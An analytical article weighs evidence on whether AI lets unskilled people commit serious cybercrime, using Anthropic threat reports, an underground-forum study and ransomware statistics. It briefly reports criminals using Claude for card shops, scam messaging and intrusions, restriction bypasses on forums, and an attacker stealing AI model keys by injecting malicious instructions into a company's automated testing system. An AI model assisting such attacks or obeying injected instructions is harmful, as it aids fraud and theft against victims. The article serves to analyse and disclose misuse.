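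The stolen-card shop was open by invitation only. Its Spanish-speaking operator used Claude Code to help connect it to three outside services that check whether cards still work. If one service failed, the shop switched to another, and it spaced out the checks to avoid attention. Anthropic writes that such a system would typically need "teams of skilled developers". That seems exaggerated, because switching between services and limiting the rate of requests are common tasks in web programming. Anthropic also describes the operator as technically sophisticated, so the case is better evidence that AI saves labour than that it replaces skill. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a more elaborate card shop, run by a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, that included cardholders' full personal details and a map of their addresses.

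The romance-scam bot more clearly replaced a skill, in this case writing. The Telegram bot's operators advertised Claude as the model with high emotional intelligence. A scammer could ask it for a compliment to send to a victim, or for replies suited to a stage of the deception. Other models produced profile images. The service's messages were mostly in Chinese, while the intended victims were in the United States, Japan and Korea. People used to recognise such scams partly by their clumsy language, which a model removes. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the bot's 10,000 or more monthly users ran scams or how many people they deceived. Anthropic found the bot through an independent researcher's tip.

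Most of the entry on the synthetic-identity service duplicates the one on the card shop, so readers can't tell what kind of identities the service produced, who bought them or what Claude built. Anthropic doesn't say what action it took against any of the four services.

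## Does AI give unskilled people the means to commit serious cybercrime?

Arguments about AI and cybercrime often treat three claims as one: that AI lets skilled criminals do more, that it lets unskilled people start, and that it increases the total harm. Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, a few experienced extortionists could use AI to double the damage even if no unskilled people took up crime. AI could also help thousands of newcomers start without their achieving much.

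The claims also need different evidence. An investigator could show that AI helps skilled criminals do more by comparing how many victims the same people handled, and how quickly, before and after they adopted it. Showing that AI lets unskilled people start requires knowing what they could do without it. The cleanest test would be a trial in which novices try to break into a practice network, half with an AI model and half with only a search engine. Without a trial, the investigator needs good evidence of a person's earlier ability. Measuring AI's effect on total harm requires counting victims and losses, then ruling out other reasons for a change.

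The August 2025 report gave stronger evidence that AI helps skilled criminals than that it enables unskilled people to commit serious cybercrime. GTG-2002 was probably a competent intruder, and Anthropic inferred GTG-5004's dependence on Claude from logs it hasn't published. Much more evidence has come out since, and most of it supports the same conclusion.

### Anthropic's case in September 2026

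By September 2026, Anthropic was making the claim about unskilled attackers more boldly. One heading in that month's report reads "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The company judges uplift by speed, scale and depth, which roughly mean how fast an attacker works, how many targets they can handle and how far they get. These measure what someone achieved with AI, so an expert could score as highly as a beginner.

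The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates that Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014 did very well by these measures. In one intrusion, they started with a single stolen developer token, which works as a digital key for logging in, and took full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

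These people weren't beginners. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, and one affiliate ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys left there by mistake. AI replaced some knowledge. Anthropic writes that operators often may not have understood the systems they were in and left the details to the model. That greatly helps a criminal who already has working credentials, but it is much less useful to someone who can't get any.

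GTG-50029 is more plausibly an unskilled attacker. This French-speaking hacker with political aims worked alone in spring 2026 against European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacker broke into at least 14. The hacker took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions. They also built a search engine for tens of millions of rows of stolen and leaked data, and put it on the dark web so that visitors could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement.

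A hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, to create administrator accounts on at least four sites. Claude helped develop and debug the attack in a single session. Anthropic offers this as an example of AI turning low-level hacktivists into advanced threats, but it doesn't describe what the person could do before. They may have been a novice, which would make AI's contribution remarkable, or a good web programmer, which would make the attack much less surprising.

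The tools attackers use are a stronger argument that the skill barrier is falling. GTG-2002 had to write an instruction file, which took some knowledge of how intrusions work. The hacktivist and at least one other attacker in the September report used public frameworks such as PentAGI, which organise AI agents to carry out the stages of an attack. Anyone can download one, so a beginner no longer has to know everything that went into GTG-2002's file. Anthropic has no figures on how far beginners get with these frameworks.

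Anthropic also qualifies its claim. None of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique. They used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, and although the WordPress flaw was new, it belongs to a well-known class of bug. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. Anthropic writes that AI cuts attackers' costs and the skill and labour each campaign needs, but leaves the potential payoffs largely unchanged.

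Suppose an intrusion costs $2,000 in labour and has a one-in-twenty chance of earning $20,000. The expected income is $1,000, so a sensible criminal leaves that target alone. If AI cuts the cost to $200, the same target is worth attacking. By this reasoning, attacks on small and poorly defended organisations should increase, as Anthropic also expects. The extra attacks could come from newcomers or from experienced criminals with time to spare.

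### What criminals write on forums

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas looked for the newcomers directly. They searched a Cambridge University database of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, using terms such as "Claude", "GPT" and "vibe coding". They found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025, and read 3,203 of them closely. A language model had picked out most of these as being about AI coding. They also needed the 600 random threads they added, because the model's selection alone gave a misleading picture of what people on the forums were doing.

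The researchers saw little sign of novices succeeding at cybercrime with AI. Beginners asked for free access to "dark AI" services, chatbots advertised as having no safety restrictions, but they found no significant evidence that anyone had used one to learn to hack or build a working tool. Users of mainstream chatbots said you had to know enough programming to spot the mistakes. Ways around these chatbots' restrictions became hard to find after late 2024 and usually stopped working within days. Beginners could more easily use pre-made scripts, which were cheap or free, much like the crude ransomware that Sophos found on sale in 2023 and 2024. AI made more difference in crimes that were already automated, such as running social media bots and filling spam websites with text.

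The researchers later extended the data to 10 July 2026 and read a new sample of 575 threads. They found that people on the forums began using Claude in large numbers in January, mostly for general programming. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get useful results. Other users announced that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Some of them might not have been able to finish it a year earlier, which would support Anthropic's position. But their complaints support the researchers' view that technical skill was never the main obstacle to making a living from cybercrime.

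Hughes and colleagues call "vibe hacking" a misleading term because most of what the model does is fairly basic programming. That is a fair description of the forums, but it fits the August extortion case less well, because Claude was running commands inside victims' networks. The researchers also write that examples almost always involve states or state-linked groups. They cite Anthropic's November 2025 espionage report, but not the August report, whose best-known case involved an ordinary criminal.

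Their objection to company case studies is stronger. They argue that security companies have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon, and that a striking case may never lead to harm on any scale. The same objection applies to Anthropic's cases, which it chose because they were notable.

The forum data are also biased. Anyone can join these forums, so the study largely misses invite-only groups and bigger gangs, and people who have found a profitable method have good reason to keep quiet about it. The ShinyHunters affiliate who searched the Android apps did business through Telegram, and the hacktivist worked alone, with no obvious need for a forum. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were making a real difference, they would expect to see people trading tools and guides, as they do with other useful methods. The lack of such trading is good evidence against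 widespread success, but a few hundred capable newcomers could easily go unnoticed. By 2026 the researchers were also seeing heavy demand for AI "skills", which may be the start of such a trade.

In *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a University of Edinburgh summary written before the 2026 extension, the researchers tell industry "don't panic yet". They think the immediate danger comes from companies and the public adopting poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could attack with little effort or skill. So even these sceptics think AI could let unskilled people commit serious crimes, though by making victims easier to attack. Anthropic's September report describes an early example, in which an actor it calls GTG-50020 obtained an AI company's keys to several AI models by feeding malicious instructions to the company's automated testing system. The actor then tried similar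 methods on about thirty AI companies in four days. Although this actor was an experienced intruder, less skilled people may be able to use the same method.

### Cases and warnings from other defenders

The clearest published case of a low-skill attacker may be one Amazon's threat intelligence team described in February 2026. The attacker used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, devices that guard the edge of an organisation's network, in over 55 countries. They got in through weak passwords and login pages exposed to the internet, and moved on when they met better defences. According to Amazon, AI enabled the attacker to attack poorly secured organisations in many countries despite their limited skill, but didn't help them much against well-defended ones.

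The security company Bitdefender investigated a more ambiguous case in autumn 2026. An affiliate of the 3AM ransomware operation had broken into the network of a group of UK schools and linked their separate systems to reach more of them. Baciu reports in *3AM Hits European Schools* that timing is part of the evidence for AI. On 13 September the attacker ran a command, repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later, and made a small change 49 seconds after that. Another 47 seconds later, the attacker had rewritten the whole command for a different tool. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite than for a small change. Over nine retries the gap stayed between 40 and 101 seconds, whereas the attacker took minutes to move on to a new task.

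Baciu thinks a person chose each step while a model handled the retries. The attacker also called the schools' backup software with the wrong port and login method, a mistake typical of a model writing from memory. Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's machine, so it couldn't identify a model or rule out someone copying text back and forth by hand. It had not investigated a case like this before. The attacker used no new techniques and was already part of a ransomware operation, so this looks like someone with criminal connections using a model to save effort on fiddly work. It is unknown how much of that work they could have done alone.

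Bob McArdle, director of cybercrime research at the security company TrendAI, gave a similar account of the ransomware trade as a whole at a conference in Dublin on 11 November. *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years* (Coker, 2026) reports him saying that ransomware groups had mainly used AI to work faster and more efficiently, for example to find the most valuable files or handle the start of a negotiation. The basic process hadn't changed. Specialist brokers still sell access to networks, and attackers still steal data as well as encrypting it.

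McArdle expects that to change in 2027. Frameworks such as Artex, which find and exploit weaknesses quickly, would let attackers get into networks without paying a broker. He also predicts that there will be more ransomware groups and that large ones will take over small ones. If he is right about access, AI will have removed one of the main obstacles for newcomers, who still have to buy access or know how to get it. But this is a forecast, and his company sells protection against such attacks.

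In February 2026, before McArdle spoke, the security company CrowdStrike warned that the number of attacks using AI had nearly doubled in a year, as Palmer reports in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (2026). CrowdStrike sells security and incident response, so it too has a commercial interest in the trend. A count of attacks also doesn't show how skilled the attackers were.

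Neither the forum study nor Anthropic's report can show whether newcomers were behind the rise, because the study doesn't cover closed groups and Anthropic sees only the attackers who use Claude.

### Victims and payments

In October 2026, CBS News reported that 84% of surveyed ransomware victims had experienced attacks in which criminals exploited AI. This much-repeated figure is a share of victims, but the article's headline, *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, wrongly presents it as a share of attacks. An organisation that suffered five attacks, one of them with AI, could count towards the 84%. The figure comes from the *Ransomware Risk Report*, an annual survey of IT and security professionals by Semperis, a company that sells security products.

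The figure also depends on victims knowing what their attackers used, so it is better evidence of what security staff believe than of what criminals do. Bitdefender's specialists examined the 3AM intrusion command by command and still couldn't be sure how a model was involved. *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) reports on another survey with a similar problem, because victims can't know how the same attack would have gone without AI.

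Victim counts are more useful, though they measure ransomware in general. TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025* (2026) reports an 8% rise in ransomware attacks in 2025, a record, and quotes the security company Malwarebytes as saying that intrusions by people at keyboards "still dominated". Between April 2025 and March 2026, Zscaler, another security company, counted 7,366 victims on the sites where gangs publish stolen data, 3% fewer than the year before. But the ten groups that leaked the most took 896 terabytes, nearly four times as much as in the previous year. Zscaler lists AI-assisted tools as one of several possible reasons for the increase, according to Hinton's *Ransomware Victim Counts Held Flat. The Stolen Data Didn't* (2026).

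The numbers then rose steeply. Hemenway (2026), in *Ransomware Attacks Rise 50% in Q3, Says NordLayer*, reports an increase of more than 50% on the third quarter of 2025. GuidePoint Security counted a record 2,760 victims in the same quarter of 2026. Its own clients, however, had become less willing to pay. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, gives these figures for the cases in which GuidePoint negotiated:

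| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | 18 | 29 |
| Share of clients who paid | 50% | just under 21% |
| Average payment | $240,000 | $321,000 |

These figures imply that about nine clients paid a total of roughly $2.2 million in 2025, and about six paid a total of $1.9 million in 2026. Attackers made slightly less money from more attacks, though the sample is very small and leans towards severe cases.

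The drop in payments also makes the victim counts harder to interpret, because gangs mostly publish the names of victims who refuse to pay. If the share refusing rose from 50% to 79% everywhere, as it did among GuidePoint's clients, the number of published names would grow by more than half even if the number of attacks stayed the same. The real effect is probably smaller, but more refusals may explain some of the apparent rise in attacks.

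Even a real increase wouldn't show that AI had brought in unskilled people. *Ransomware Crews Haven't Needed AI To Get In* (Hinton, 2026) reports a record 89 ransomware groups, but not necessarily more criminals. Lauren Winchester, who leads cyber risk services at the insurer Travelers, told Hinton that most groups still get in through vulnerable VPNs and cheap access bought from brokers. Max Henderson, who heads incident response at the consultancy Kroll, thinks AI matters more. He says in Hinton's *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says* (2026) that attacks increased every month in 2026, and that data theft and AI have opened extortion to people working alone. Henderson has led more than 1,000 investigations, so his impression deserves some weight, although Kroll sells help with this problem. But GTG-2002 shows that lone extortionists aren't necessarily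 unskilled.

### Complaints about Anthropic's motives

Critics accuse Anthropic of using its threat reports to advertise its models or to win support for regulation that would suit it. The best-known complaints concern the November 2025 espionage report. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no technical indicators that defenders could use to check its account or look for the same attackers. Hughes and colleagues argue more broadly that the AI industry's dramatic warnings make the technology look more powerful to investors and encourage rules that only large companies can meet.

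These criticisms partly apply to the August report, since Anthropic shared its indicators from the extortion case only privately. Some passages in the later report also read like advertising. Anthropic writes that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and mentions their safeguards. Nobody outside the company can easily check this.

Anthropic says it publishes because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse of its services, and because other developers and governments can learn from the cases. The September report partly answers Beaumont's objection. It includes internet addresses, domains and other indicators for several of the groups, and one of its espionage cases overlaps with a July 2026 Microsoft report that described the same method of attacking hotel guests through the Wi-Fi. Parts of the report are embarrassing for a company that sells AI, such as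 the case of a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign using keys stolen from customers.

Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to give less weight to its wording and its general claims about "sophisticated" attacks, but a weaker reason to doubt that the events took place, especially now that Bitdefender and Amazon have described similar behaviour based on their own evidence.
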